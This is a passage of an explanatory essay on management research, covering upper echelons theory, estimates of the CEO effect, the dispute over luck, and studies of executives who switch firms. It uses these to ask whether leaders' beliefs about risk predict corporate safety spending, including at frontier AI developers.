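# Executives' Beliefs and Corporate Spending: Management Research and Its Use for Predicting AI Developers' Safety Investment

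## Upper echelons theory and what it predicts

According to upper echelons theory, a firm's choices partly reflect the experiences, values and beliefs of its top executives. Hambrick and Mason (1984) named the theory and first stated it in full in *Upper Echelons*. Researchers in management, finance, marketing and accounting have since used it to study research budgets, acquisitions, entry into foreign markets and many other kinds of corporate spending.

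The theory bears on whether an outsider who knows what a company's leader believes about a danger can predict what the company will spend to address it. The question applies to a chemical manufacturer and its storage tanks, and also to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these developers' leaders have spoken at length about the dangers of their own products while publishing little about their safety budgets.

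Hambrick and Mason claimed only that managers' backgrounds "partially" predict a firm's strategic choices and performance. In *Upper echelons research in marketing*, Whitler, Lee, Krause and colleagues (2021) distinguish this theory from the broader study of boards, chief executives (CEOs) and top teams, which also draws on theories about incentives, resources and social identity.

### From a hazard report to a budget

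Hambrick and Mason's 1984 theory starts from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people lack the knowledge and calculating ability to find the best option in complex situations. Most earlier writers on strategy had explained a firm's conduct by its industry, competitors and costs, and assumed that managers could analyse a situation and pick the best response. According to Bekos and Chari's (2026) review of the field, *Upper Echelons Theory*, executives with these limits fall back on past experience and mental shortcuts, and act on the situation as they perceive it. Hambrick and Mason wrote that an executive's experience and values "create a screen between the situation and the eventual perception of it". Information passes through this screen in stages.

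Ruiz and Olsen run similar chemical firms, each with ten storage tanks of the same design. An engineering consultancy sends both firms the same report. Each tank has a 1 in 200 chance of rupturing each year, and new valves for all ten would cost $30 million.

The screen begins with a limited field of vision. No executive can watch everything that happens in and around a firm, and experience influences where each one looks. Ruiz used to manage a plant and has engineering reports sent directly to her. Olsen came up through finance and watches lenders, rivals and the share price, so his copy of the report sits with the operations director for a month. The next stage is selective perception, in which an executive takes in only some of the things in view. When both have opened the report, Ruiz lingers over the photographs of corroded valves and Olsen turns to the table of costs.

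Each then interprets what they have seen. Both have the same correct figure, 1 in 200. Olsen reads it as a remote chance. Ruiz reasons that ten tanks over ten years make a hundred tank-years, so the chance of at least one rupture is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, if the tanks fail independently. They choose what to do only after interpreting the figure. Ruiz orders the valves, and Olsen asks for another opinion and puts the job off to the next maintenance cycle.

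Much of the difference between them arose before anyone deliberated. During the month when the report was elsewhere, Olsen had no belief about the tanks, and if a survey had asked him how dangerous they were, he would have made up an opinion on the spot.

It is less clear whose perceptions an outsider should study. Hambrick and Mason expected the whole top management team to predict a firm's choices better than the CEO alone, because executives share decision-making. Critics replied that teams do not decide everything together. Hambrick came to accept much of this, and Bekos and Chari describe the resulting advice to study the people in charge of the particular decision. For the tanks, that might be the CEO, the finance chief and the head of operations. In practice, researchers have studied the CEO more often. Of the 169 articles that Whitler and colleagues examined, 46% dealt with the CEO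 and 28% with the top team.

### Beliefs, values and traits

"What the leader thinks" covers at least three things. A belief is about what is true, for example that the tanks have a 39% chance of failing within ten years. A value is about what matters, such as how much the neighbours' safety should count against the dividend. A trait is a lasting habit of judgement, such as overconfidence, which means overrating one's prospects or the precision of one's forecasts.

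A leader's beliefs and values can have opposing effects on spending. Suppose that a rupture would cost the firm $50 million and its neighbours $100 million, and that the new valves would remove the danger for $30 million. At a 39% chance of rupture, the expected loss over ten years is about $20 million for the firm and $39 million for the neighbours. A leader who counts only the firm's losses will not buy the valves. Another who agrees about the danger but counts the neighbours' losses in full will buy them, because the expected loss is then $59 million. But a leader who cares just as much about the neighbours and puts the chance of rupture at 10% expects a loss of only $15 million, and will not buy them. So a leader's stated belief about a risk, even an alarming one, does not settle what the firm will spend. Traits affect spending less directly. An overconfident leader, for example, may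 accept the consultancy's average and still assume that the firm's own tanks are better kept than most.

*From Values to Value* (Rindova and Martins, 2018) goes further and argues that values shape what executives notice as well as how they finally weigh their options. Beliefs and mental models aim to represent the surroundings accurately, whereas values draw attention to whatever threatens or serves the things a person cherishes, so the same cue stands out more to one executive than to another. The paper's leading example is Howard Schultz of Starbucks, who has often spoken of growing up poor and watching his injured father struggle for income, and whose company gave benefits even to part-time staff. The example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it, because Rindova and Martins picked a famous success and relied partly on Schultz's own account of the reasons for it.

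Researchers in this field use terms loosely, which makes their studies easy to misread. Rindova and Martins insist that values differ from beliefs, yet one of the standard definitions they quote describes values as "concepts or beliefs" about desirable ends. *CEO personality and ideological corporate political activity* groups research on narcissism, hubris, values and political ideology under "traits". Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, treat ideology as a sign of an executive's values. None of this work measures whether an executive thinks a particular danger is real. A finding that leaders with certain values spend more on social causes therefore doesn't show what a leader with a certain estimate of a risk will do. The distinction also matters in practice, because a second engineering report could change Olsen's estimate of the danger but probably wouldn't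 change how much he cares about the neighbours.

### Proxies and the black box

Few chief executives will take a psychological test for a researcher, so Hambrick and Mason proposed using proxies, observable facts that stand in for what researchers cannot observe. They suggested age, functional background (such as finance or engineering), other career experience, education, social origins, financial position, and how much the members of a top team differ on these points. Later researchers added others, including records of political donations. Such facts are public, they cover executives who would never answer a questionnaire, and anyone can check the coding. *Constructs and Construct Measurement in Upper Echelons Research* reports that there are hundreds of upper echelons studies and describes reliance on demographic proxies as their underlying method.

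Some of the proxies predict spending. Bekos and Chari cite evidence that younger executives invest more in research and development, as do executives who own a lot of their company's stock. It is harder to say why. A younger executive may tolerate more risk, or may expect to be around when the research pays off. Large stockholdings are evidence of an executive's incentives, and perhaps not of beliefs. Critics have objected since the 1990s that a proxy may correlate with a choice even though researchers don't observe the mental process that supposedly connects them.

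In the theory's official update, *Upper echelons theory*, Hambrick (2007) conceded that very few studies had tried to confirm that executives' characteristics affect how they process information. He called the route from an executive's profile to a strategic choice "the proverbial black box", in a passage that *Opening the Black Box of Upper Echelons* quotes as its starting point. He also argued that the theory should predict well where executives have managerial discretion, meaning that they are free to choose among many options. It should also predict well under heavy job demands, because leaders who are short of time fall back on habit and disposition, while those with time to spare can study the facts and choose closer to what the facts support. On that reasoning, Olsen's career in finance would predict his choices better when he is rushed.

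Researchers have since studied how executives' characteristics affect company decisions, with partial success. Cho and Hambrick, studying airlines after deregulation, found that what managers paid attention to partly explained the link between the top team's make-up and changes in strategy. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the 1984 argument, but it comes from one industry at an unusual time. A review of more than 100 articles, *How and Why Top Executives Influence Innovation* (2025), sorts the proposed mechanisms into motivations, cognitions, leadership behaviours and influences, with eleven sub-categories, but describes the field as fragmented.

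*Metacritiques of Upper Echelons Theory* (Neely, Lovelace, Cowen and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest review of the theory's criticisms. Bekos and Chari draw two points from it. First, demographic proxies capture broad tendencies but miss the psychology that is supposed to drive executives' choices. Second, strategic actions depend on so many circumstances inside and outside the firm that it is hard to isolate the executive's influence. For example, a company whose whole business is searching for new products will keep innovating under almost any executive. Hambrick's own assessment was more favorable. His encyclopedia entry, *Upper Echelons Theory* (2016), counted dozens of studies as confirming the theory's basic logic.

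### The case that leaders matter little

When Hambrick and Mason wrote, the leading theories of organisations gave executives a small role. Population ecology, which Hannan and Freeman introduced in 1977, holds that organisations are too inert to adapt when conditions change, so populations of firms change mostly because some firms die and firms with different structures replace them. Institutional theory, in the version DiMaggio and Powell published in 1983, holds that firms in the same line of work become more alike. Laws and powerful customers push them to act in similar ways, managers who are unsure what to do copy firms that look successful, and professionals with the same training bring the same ideas to different firms.

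Both theories can accept that Ruiz and Olsen see the tanks differently, but they claim that this difference never affects the budget. If a regulator requires the new valves, or an insurer will not cover tanks without them, both firms buy them. If nobody in the industry replaces valves early, Ruiz's board may not approve the money. On this view, an outsider trying to predict safety spending should look at regulations and rivals' spending, and does not need to interview the CEO.

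Both sides can be partly right, and Hambrick and Mason's "partially" leaves room for that. They disagree about how much executives affect firm outcomes. Researchers try to settle this by estimating the CEO effect, the share of the variation in a firm outcome that they attribute statistically to who the chief executive is. Upper echelons researchers have been slow to address the other side's concerns. Management scholars writing on Social Science Space observed that the main reviews of the theory had paid little attention to the environment in which top teams work.

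### Correlation, fixed effects and the matching problem

Almost all the evidence in this field begins as a correlation. If firms whose leaders worry about accidents spend more on preventing them, the worry may cause the spending, or the firms may run dangerous plants that cause both. The spending may also cause the worry, because a firm with a large safety department has more people telling the CEO what could go wrong.

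The usual remedy is to add fixed effects, statistical controls that remove every stable difference between firms, industries or years. In its simplest form the calculation is:

spending(firm, year) = β × concern(firm, year) + firm effect + year effect + error

The firm effect absorbs whatever is always true of a company, such as a dangerous line of business, and the year effect absorbs whatever affects all companies at once, such as a new law. β, the estimated effect of the leader's concern, therefore depends on change within a firm over time. If one firm usually spends 4% of its budget on safety and another 1%, the gap of three percentage points does not affect β. If the first firm's share rises from 3.8% to 4.2% when its leader becomes more worried, while the other firm's share stays the same, β is estimated from that rise of 0.4 points.

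Fixed effects cannot control for things that change within a firm at the same time as the leader's views. A near miss at the plant may frighten the CEO and also force repairs that any CEO would have paid for. In *The business case for demographic diversity in strategic leadership teams*, Sieweke, Hentschel and colleagues (2024) examined 64 studies from leading journals on whether diverse boards and top teams improve company performance. They judged that 7 gave plausible evidence of cause and effect, rated 44 as implausible, and found too little information to judge the other 13. They applied a strict standard, rating any study that relied on control variables alone as implausible, even if it used fixed effects, because they thought it almost impossible to control for everything relevant. An implausible rating therefore means that a study failed to establish its causal claim, not that the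 claim is false. The review covered diversity and performance, so the proportions may not hold for beliefs and spending, but researchers on beliefs often use the same methods.

Research on leaders has a further difficulty of its own, called the matching problem. Firms may hire leaders who already fit their plans, in which case the leader is not the cause of what follows. For example, after a rupture at a competitor, Olsen's board might decide to spend heavily on tanks and replace Olsen with someone known for caution. Spending would then rise in the year the new CEO arrives. Fixed effects could not separate the CEO's influence from the board's, because the board changed its mind and its CEO at the same time. Bekos and Chari note that boards often choose executives suited to carrying out a course the board already wants, and appoint outsiders when they want to break with the past. The firm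 can also influence the leader. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization*, studies political ideology in top teams and asks whether like-minded people get the jobs or people's views shift once they have them.

The matching problem matters less for forecasting a firm's safety budget than for trying to raise it. The appointment of a cautious CEO helps a forecaster even if the board had already decided on the spending, because the appointment reveals the board's plan. But the same correlation between CEO and budget could be useless to someone who hopes to raise the budget by changing the CEO's mind or getting a different CEO appointed.

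## How much firms' conduct varies with the chief executive

A CEO's beliefs can help predict a firm's budget only if budgets differ from one CEO to the next. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much the CEO matters, whatever the reason. Their main tool is variance partitioning, which splits the variation in an outcome into shares credited to years, industries, firms and CEOs. This method requires a record of who ran which firm and when, but no information about what any CEO thinks.

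### Splitting up the variation

The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor began this line of work in 1972 with a study of profit margins at 167 large American corporations from 1946 to 1965. They added factors to a statistical model in a fixed order. Calendar year came first, because a recession lowers profits almost everywhere, followed by the averages for each industry, each firm and finally each CEO. They credited each factor with the additional variance (the average squared distance from the overall mean) that the model explained once that factor was included. The share credited to CEOs, called the CEO effect, was 14.5%. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) lists this figure beside later American estimates, which range from 8.7% to 31.6% and mostly fall between 10% and 20%.

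The estimated CEO share depends heavily on the order of entry. If a prosperous company has had a run of good CEOs, the data cannot show whether the company or its CEOs deserve the credit, and the calculation gives the shared part to whichever enters first. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, tried both orders on about 20,000 firm-years of data. CEOs accounted for 18.0% of the variation in return on assets (profit divided by assets) when they entered last, which is the cautious choice, and 52.8% when they entered first. Many recent researchers instead use multilevel modelling, which estimates all the shares together and accounts for the grouping of CEOs within firms and firms within industries.

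Scholars have never agreed on whether 10% to 20% is a lot. Lieberson and O'Connor themselves wavered, and others have cited their result as proof that leaders hardly matter. Thomas (1988) argued that the same study and its successors had consistently shown that individual leaders make a difference. One reason for the disagreement is that variance is in squared units, which makes moderate influences look small. If CEOs account for 16% of the variance in profits, the standard deviation of their contributions is 40% of the standard deviation of profits, because 0.4² = 0.16.

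Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, give a typical modern estimate of how much firms' performance varies with the CEO. Using a multilevel model of return on assets at American firms between 1990 and 2009, they attributed 22.9% of the variation to the CEO, 18.1% to the firm, 2.3% to the year and 1.8% to the industry, leaving 54.9% unexplained. Lieberson and O'Connor's method gave a CEO share of 15.7% on the same data. The multilevel estimate of the CEO's share had risen from 13.8% for 1950 to 1969, when the firm accounted for 44.4% and the industry for 12.1%. Quigley and Hambrick suggest that pressure from investors, faster competition and a wider choice of strategies may have made individual CEOs matter more. An estimate from one period may therefore be a poor guide to another.

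### Judging CEOs against what they inherited

All these calculations compare a CEO with the firm's average over the whole period, which includes the CEO's own years and those of later CEOs. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, illustrate the effect with an imaginary firm that has three successive CEOs with equally long tenures. The firm scores 5 on some measure under the first, 10 under the second and 12 under the third, for an average of 9. Under the older method, the second CEO's contribution is therefore 10 − 9 = 1, although the score doubled when she took over. Her calculated contribution would be even lower if her successor had done better. If the third CEO had scored 18, the average would have been 11 and the second CEO's contribution −1.

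Hambrick and Quigley designed the CEO-in-context method, a form of variance partitioning, to avoid this by judging each CEO against the conditions inherited from the predecessor. In the example, the second CEO's contribution becomes 10 − 5 = 5, and the third's falls from 3 to 2. For profitability, the method replaces the firm's long-run average with its return on assets in the two years before the CEO started and its stock-market valuation relative to its industry. It also replaces the industry's long-run average with the results of the industry's other firms in the year being analyzed.

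Lou Gerstner's ranking among CEOs depends heavily on the method used. He took over IBM in 1993, when it was losing money, and its return on assets averaged 5.2% during his tenure and 9.4% under his successor, Sam Palmisano. The older methods rank Gerstner in the bottom quarter because they compare him with an average that includes Palmisano's good years, while the CEO-in-context method ranks him in the top tenth. Across 830 CEOs at 315 firms, Hambrick and Quigley attributed 38.5% of the variation in return on assets to the CEO using the CEO-in-context method, compared with 16.3% using Lieberson and O'Connor's procedure and 20.4% using multilevel modelling.

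Hambrick and Quigley deny that their new method simply credits CEOs with variation that belongs to the firm, since a CEO who leaves the firm as he found it adds nothing to the estimate. Their estimated CEO effect also rises with the amount of discretion that experts say an industry gives executives, from 28.3% in low-discretion industries to 35.0% in medium and 42.4% in high. The older methods produced their lowest estimates for the medium group.

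Even so, two years of results are weak evidence of how a company normally performs. Suppose that a usually profitable firm has two bad years, replaces its CEO and then returns to normal. The method will attribute the recovery to the new CEO, even if it would have happened anyway. This is a reason to treat 38.5% as a high estimate. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The "CEO in context" technique revisited*, repeated the analysis on a much larger American sample and generally confirmed the high CEO effect, though with a larger share for the firm and a smaller one for the industry. Their replication makes it unlikely that the result was peculiar to the original sample, but such recoveries would inflate the estimate in any sample.

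### The CEO's share of social responsibility

A firm decides its own safety budget, whereas its profits also depend on customers, rivals and the economy. Wernicke and colleagues applied the CEO-in-context method to corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning voluntary company action to benefit people other than shareholders. Researchers usually measure CSR with rating agencies' scores. The main scores in this study come from KLD, an agency that records strengths and concerns in six areas: community, diversity, employees, environment, human rights and products. A firm with six strengths and four concerns scores 2.

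The sample covers 1,199 CEOs at 819 American firms from 1993 to 2015. CEOs accounted for 29.8% of the variation in scores, the state of the firm when the CEO took over for 33.8%, the industry for 4.1% and the year for 3.9%. In a second dataset, Asset4, which covers 380 CEOs at 298 firms, CEOs accounted for 30.3% and the inherited state of the firm for 42.7%. In both datasets, a forecaster would learn more from the state of the firm a CEO inherited than from who the CEO was. The sample excludes anyone who had led a company since its founding, because they have no predecessor to serve as a baseline.

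The CEO effect was similar in all six areas, between 26.4% and 28.3%. When Wernicke and colleagues counted only concerns, the CEO effect was lower, at 21.2%, and the industry's share was 13.5%, compared with an industry share of 2.4% for strengths alone. Preventing accidents probably has more in common with avoiding concerns than with earning strengths such as good works in the community. If so, the CEO may matter somewhat less for accident prevention, and the industry more, than in the overall results.

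To check for the matching problem, Wernicke and colleagues looked separately at 359 changes of CEO that followed a death, a health problem or a normal retirement, where the board had probably not removed the old CEO to change the firm's course. The CEO effect was 26.9%, close to the full-sample figure, and they conclude that matching does not explain the main result. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a board that did not choose when its CEO would leave still chooses the successor, and may choose one who favours the changes it already wants.

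The CEO effect was larger where executives had more discretion, as upper echelons theory predicts. CEOs accounted for 32.7% of the variation in CSR in industries that experts rate as giving executives a lot of freedom, and 27.0% in those rated as giving little. The results were similar when firms were divided by their liquid assets at the time the CEO took over, with 32.9% for firms that had ample assets and 27.0% for firms that had few. Diamond (2026), writing for general readers, makes a similar distinction when he advises ambitious executives to run a perfume company rather than a public utility. For CSR, though, the difference is modest, and CEOs in the more constrained groups still accounted for over a quarter of the variation.

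The choice of method makes more difference. Wernicke and colleagues ran four other analyses on the KLD scores, and all of them gave smaller CEO effects:

| Method | Year | Industry | Firm | CEO | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-in-context | 3.9% | 4.1% | 33.8% | 29.8% | 28.4% |
| Multilevel modelling | 4.8% | 4.1% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 31.1% |
| CEOs who switched firms, and other CEOs of the same firms | 5.0% | 12.9% | 33.0% | 15.3% | 33.8% |
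| Lieberson and O'Connor's procedure | 5.6% | 7.1% | 46.0% | 12.7% | 28.6% |
| CEOs who switched firms only | 5.4% | 13.2% | 33.7% | 6.8% | 40.9% |

The estimates use different samples as well as different methods. The lowest covers only 48 CEOs, who each led at least two of the 92 firms in that sample, and it counts only tendencies that a CEO showed at more than one firm. It is more useful for judging whether a leader will repeat past conduct in a new job, while the CEO-in-context figure is more useful for judging how far firms depart from their previous course under a new leader. None of the five estimates measures spending in dollars, and a rating can change because a company publishes a new policy that costs it very little.

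### The dispute over luck

All of these methods count whatever differs between one tenure and the next as part of the CEO effect, including luck. Tenures are often short, so luck may not average out within them. According to the trade publication Carrier Management (2015), this problem led the management scholar Markus Fitza to ask how much of the CEO effect was due to chance.

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, used a simulation to test how much of the measured CEO effect could be due to chance. He first applied the Lieberson and O'Connor procedure to real companies and got a CEO effect of 17.7% on return on assets. He then repeated the analysis with every firm's return in every year replaced by a random number, drawn from a distribution with the same mean and spread as the real data. No CEO could have influenced these numbers, so the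 CEO effect should have been zero, but it averaged 13.3% over 100 trials, with an upper confidence limit of 13.8%. Subtracting that limit from 17.7% leaves 3.9%, and Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation in performance was clearly distinguishable from chance.

Random numbers produce a CEO effect because the averages of small groups differ by chance. When a researcher sorts random numbers under labels, each extra label accounts on average for about 1/(n − 1) of the variance, where n is the number of observations. Quigley and Graffin repeated Fitza's simulation with 20,348 firm-years, 1,399 firms and 3,627 CEOs. With the firms already in the model, the CEOs add 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 labels, which should account for 2,228 / 20,347, or about 11%, of the variance. Their simulation gave a CEO effect of 11.0%.

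Quigley and Graffin replied that researchers can correct for the noise that CEO labels pick up. Adjusted R-squared, a standard measure of how well a model fits, includes a penalty for every label. With that penalty, the CEO effect was 0.0% on the random data and 13.0% on the real data. With multilevel modelling, it was 0.1% and 21.8%. Fitza's subtraction also removes too much, because all the variation in his simulation was random. In real data, a good part of the variation comes from lasting differences between firms and industries, which leaves less noise for the CEO labels to pick up.

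This answers the statistical half of Fitza's criticism. Quigley and Graffin acknowledge that they haven't dealt with the other half, which concerns luck that lasts for much of a CEO's tenure. One of their examples is Mary Barra, who took over General Motors and inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches that stemmed from decisions made years earlier. They expect the effects of such events to cancel out over many CEOs, since luck can make a CEO's influence look smaller than it is as easily as it can make it look larger.

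That argument holds for averages but not for variances. Suppose half of all CEOs add 2 points to their firms' results and half subtract 2, so the variance due to CEOs is 4. Let luck add or subtract 1 point, independently of ability. The results are then +3, +1, −1 and −3 in equal numbers, and their variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. Luck makes some CEOs look more ordinary than they are, but it still raises the measured CEO effect from 4 to 5.

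Fitza (2017) argued in reply, in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, that under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects firms, the effect of CEO leadership is almost indistinguishable from chance, whichever method researchers use. The original simulation drew a new random number every year, but real luck often persists. A hit product or a lawsuit can affect profits for as long as a typical CEO stays. If those effects begin and end with the CEO's tenure, no method that uses only profits and dates can separate them from the CEO's influence.

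Some independent evidence favours Fitza. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) used a randomisation-based test, which generally compares the real pattern with patterns that arise by chance, and found little evidence that CEOs influence their firms' performance. The same test detected significant effects of political leaders, particularly outside democracies, so it can detect leadership effects. Serious estimates of the CEO effect on profits range from close to zero to 38.5%, and the dispute is not settled.

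### Why budgets are less exposed to luck

Wernicke and colleagues chose to study CSR partly to avoid this dispute. They argue that firms decide deliberately how much to do for society, and that chance does not affect this decision.

Ruiz and Olsen's storage tanks show why the argument has some force. Their budgets show at once that Ruiz bought the valves and Olsen put them off. The accident records are much less informative. Olsen's 39% chance of at least one rupture in ten years leaves a 61% chance of none, in which case his record would look as good as hers. A researcher who partitioned the variation in valve spending would therefore be studying choices rather than the luck that largely determines ruptures.

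Lasting luck may still influence budgets, though less than it influences profits. A boom that lasts through one CEO's tenure may pay for projects that any CEO would have approved, and an accident at another company may frighten every board in the industry. Changes in the rating agencies' methods could also distort the estimates, but Wernicke and colleagues found that the CEO effect stayed between 27.7% and 29.1% when they restricted the years or rescaled the scores. Their CEO-in-context estimates also use adjusted R-squared, which removes the kind of inflation that Fitza's simulation revealed.

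### A ceiling on what beliefs can explain

A CEO effect covers everything about a leader that lasts through their tenure: beliefs, values, traits, skill, pay incentives and influence over the board. It can also include changes that coincide with the leader's arrival. Because beliefs are only one part of the CEO effect, it is an upper limit on how much they can add to a forecast that already accounts for the year, the industry and the state of the firm. Hambrick and Quigley make this point about CEOs' attributes in general, and Wernicke and colleagues repeat it for corporate social responsibility.

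Even if leaders' beliefs accounted for the entire 29.8% effect on CSR scores, their correlation with the scores as a whole, after removing context from the beliefs, would be only √0.298, or about 0.55. Their correlation with the part of the scores that context leaves unexplained would also be imperfect. If beliefs accounted for a quarter of the effect, a proportion chosen only for illustration, the correlation with the scores as a whole would be about 0.27. With the lowest estimate in the table, 6.8%, a quarter would give about 0.13. A correlation of that size could help a forecaster compare hundreds of firms, but it would be of little help in predicting one firm's budget.

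Research on separate characteristics suggests that many of them contribute to a CEO's total influence. *Do CEOs Matter to Firm Strategic Actions and Firm Performance?* (Wang, Holmes and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of 308 studies, found statistically significant associations between firms' strategic actions and four characteristics of CEOs: time in office, formal education, earlier career experience and a positive view of oneself. Strategic actions were in turn associated with later performance. These associations are not necessarily large, and none of the four characteristics is a belief about a particular danger. Characteristics can also offset one another. Among the studies that Wernicke and colleagues cite, firms led by narcissistic CEOs tended to have higher CSR scores and firms led by CEOs with hubris lower ones, so a CEO with both traits could leave the firm's score near the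 average.

The ceiling applies only to the CEO, and other executives have beliefs too. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019), in *The relative importance of CEOS and non-CEOS over firm performance*, analysed 2,687 American CEOs and 11,501 other top managers. Averaged across industries, CEOs accounted for 9.8% of the variation in return on assets and the other managers for 7.4%, though the difference was statistically uncertain. These figures suggest that an outsider who studies only the CEO may miss nearly half of what the top team contributes.

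Beliefs can also matter in ways that a CEO effect does not measure. If a CEO becomes worried about the tanks halfway through her tenure and doubles the safety budget, the analysis averages her early and late years and leaves much of the change unexplained. And if none of the CEOs in an industry buys valves because they all think the tanks are safe, the CEO effect on valve spending is zero, even though their shared belief determined that spending.

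## Executives who switch firms and unplanned departures

If Ruiz's firm spends more on valves while she runs it, variance partitioning attributes the increase to her whether or not she caused it. Researchers have tried two ways to test whether executives cause such changes. Some follow executives who change employers and check whether the same habits appear at the next firm. Others study firms that lose a CEO to death or illness, when the board had no plan to change course. The two approaches have given conflicting results.

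### Following executives from firm to firm

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tracked just over 500 top executives who each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. The sample covers about 600 firms and leaves out banks, insurers and utilities. Only 117 executives moved from one CEO job to another. The rest held another senior post, such as finance chief or head of a division, at one or both firms.

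They needed people who had moved because an executive who stays at one firm throughout gives a researcher no way to tell the person's habits from the firm's. Their model was:

policy(firm, year) = firm effect + year effect + β × firm's circumstances + executive effects + error

Bertrand and Schoar first fitted the model using the firm's circumstances, including its size, cash flow and profitability, and then added the executive effects. Adjusted R-squared rose by more than four percentage points on average.

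They also tested directly whether habits travel. For each executive, they calculated how far a policy stood above or below the level that the firm's circumstances predicted, and compared the executive's second firm with the first. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the whole difference reappeared at the second firm, and 0 that none of it did. A selection of Bertrand and Schoar's results shows how much policies differ:

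| Policy | Variation explained without executives | Variation explained with executives | Carry-over to the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends | 65% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Research and development | 78% | 83% | 0.65 |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% | 0.49 |
| Debt | 39% | 41% | 0.40 |
| Selling and administrative costs | 46% | 83% | 0.14 |
| Capital investment | 91% | 96% | 0.05 |

Research and development is probably the closest of these to a safety budget, because a firm can cut it without losing sales this year and its benefits come later, if at all. When an executive's first firm spent one percentage point more on research than predicted, the second firm tended to spend 0.65 points more than predicted. For administrative costs and capital investment, accounting for who the executives were explained a good deal more of the variation, but little of that extra variation recurred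 at their next firm, so a large rise in explained variation is weak evidence of a personal habit.

### Pollution, ratings and reports

Later researchers applied the method to other outcomes. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, found that executives affect how strongly a firm's fortunes move with the whole market. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is ESG a Managerial Style?*, studied environmental and social conduct at S&P 1500 companies, using CSR ratings, employees' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor, green technology patents, and toxic emissions recorded by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Executives added about as much explanatory power as Bertrand and Schoar had found for financial policies.

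The emissions result is especially useful because a company has to change something at its plants, or sell them, to release fewer toxic chemicals. Researchers using a related method on American companies from 2001 to 2019 found that CEOs also affect the quality of sustainability reports, but a company can publish a fuller report without spending more on the things it describes. Their sample also included CEOs who had led only one of the companies, which makes it harder to separate a CEO's effect from the effects of the period when they were in charge.

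Cai and colleagues then looked for the source of these differences and found that CEOs who had worked for a non-profit tended to have better records on all four measures. Within the same firm, the CSR score was 0.071 higher under such a CEO. They call this an increase of almost 100% because the average score was 0.08, but with an average so close to zero, even a small change is a large percentage. They also report that the difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is more informative.

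"Non-profit experience" is also a loose category. Many CEOs gained it by joining a charity's board while already running the company. Cai and colleagues estimate that the share of CEOs with such experience reached nearly 35% in 2019, but Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) put the figure at nearly 20% in an earlier draft.

### How matching could produce a travelling style

Suppose Ruiz's first firm raised safety spending from 2% to 3% of its budget while she was there. The board of a second firm, which also spends 2%, then hires her, and the firm's spending rises to 3%. The movers method attributes the increase of one percentage point at each firm to Ruiz.

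Ruiz may have had no influence at the second firm, if its board had already decided to buy valves and preferred a CEO with a suitable record. Or the board may have wanted a safety programme that it could not run without someone like her, in which case she caused the increase even though the board chose her for that purpose. Or the board may have hired her for her sales record, and she then persuaded it to buy the valves. The data look the same in all three cases. Researchers call a style that the board chose on purpose a "selected style", and one that the CEO happened to bring an "idiosyncratic style".

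A board can also misread an executive's record. Bertrand and Schoar describe an executive who happens to be at a firm during a wave of acquisitions, gains a reputation for buying companies, and gets hired by another firm that was about to start buying anyway. Researchers using the method would wrongly attribute the acquisitions to the executive's personal style.

Matching can hide executives' influence as well as exaggerate it. If a board always chooses cautious leaders, safety spending will not change when one replaces another, even if each personally sets the budget. Bertrand and Schoar note that matching alone would produce executive effects only at firms whose needs change over time.

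Bertrand and Schoar had some evidence that matching was not the full explanation. If boards were only hiring people to preside over changes already under way, policies should have started to shift before the executive arrived. Bertrand and Schoar repeated the carry-over test using the three years before each arrival, and the coefficient for research spending fell from 0.65 to 0.09. Most of the coefficients for other policies were close to zero. They also did not find the clustering of particular styles in fast-growing or slow-growing industries that matching would suggest.

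The timing test rules out the possibility that boards had already begun to change course, but they may have already decided to and been waiting for the right person. Bertrand and Schoar concede this and say they were not estimating a causal effect, because firms do not choose executives at random. Cai and colleagues found direct signs of matching in their data. Firms were more likely to appoint a CEO with non-profit experience if the outgoing CEO had it, or if the board already had a committee on social responsibility.

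### Departures nobody planned

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, used the deaths and serious illnesses of CEOs to look for idiosyncratic style. They checked whether policies changed by unusually large amounts in either direction, because the average change in spending could hide the effect if new CEOs raised it at some firms and cut it at others.

If CEOs' personal styles have variance σ², and the styles of a departing CEO and the successor have correlation ρ, then replacing the CEO adds 2σ²(1 − ρ) to the variance of changes in policy. This addition would be 2σ² if boards drew successors at random, since ρ would then be 0, and it would be zero if CEOs had no personal styles.

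Fee and colleagues found no unusual variability after executives left because of death, illness or similar causes. Small (2011) posted a summary of an earlier version under the title *Managers Who Lack Style*. It describes a panel of 8,615 American firms from 1990 to 2007 and reports no significant abnormal changes in asset growth, investment, debt or profitability after unplanned departures, which in some parts of the analysis included natural retirements.

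Policies did change by unusually large amounts after departures that the board had probably arranged, and the changes were larger where the firm had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues read this as a sign that leaders' styles do affect their firms, but that boards anticipate those styles and choose among them. An arranged succession is therefore a better predictor of a change in spending than a CEO's death.

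Part of the disagreement with Bertrand and Schoar concerns the movers method itself. Fee and colleagues concluded that styles do not transfer between employers, and in *Managers with and without Style* they also reject the usual F-test, which checks whether a whole set of executive effects could be zero. A firm's spending often stays high or low for several years at a time, so an executive who had no influence can still appear to matter in such tests. Cai and colleagues also rely on an F-test, with a correction that does not address this persistence. Bertrand and Schoar's carry-over test is less vulnerable, because a chance period of high or low spending at one firm does not by itself produce a similar period at the next.

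### How much the null result rules out

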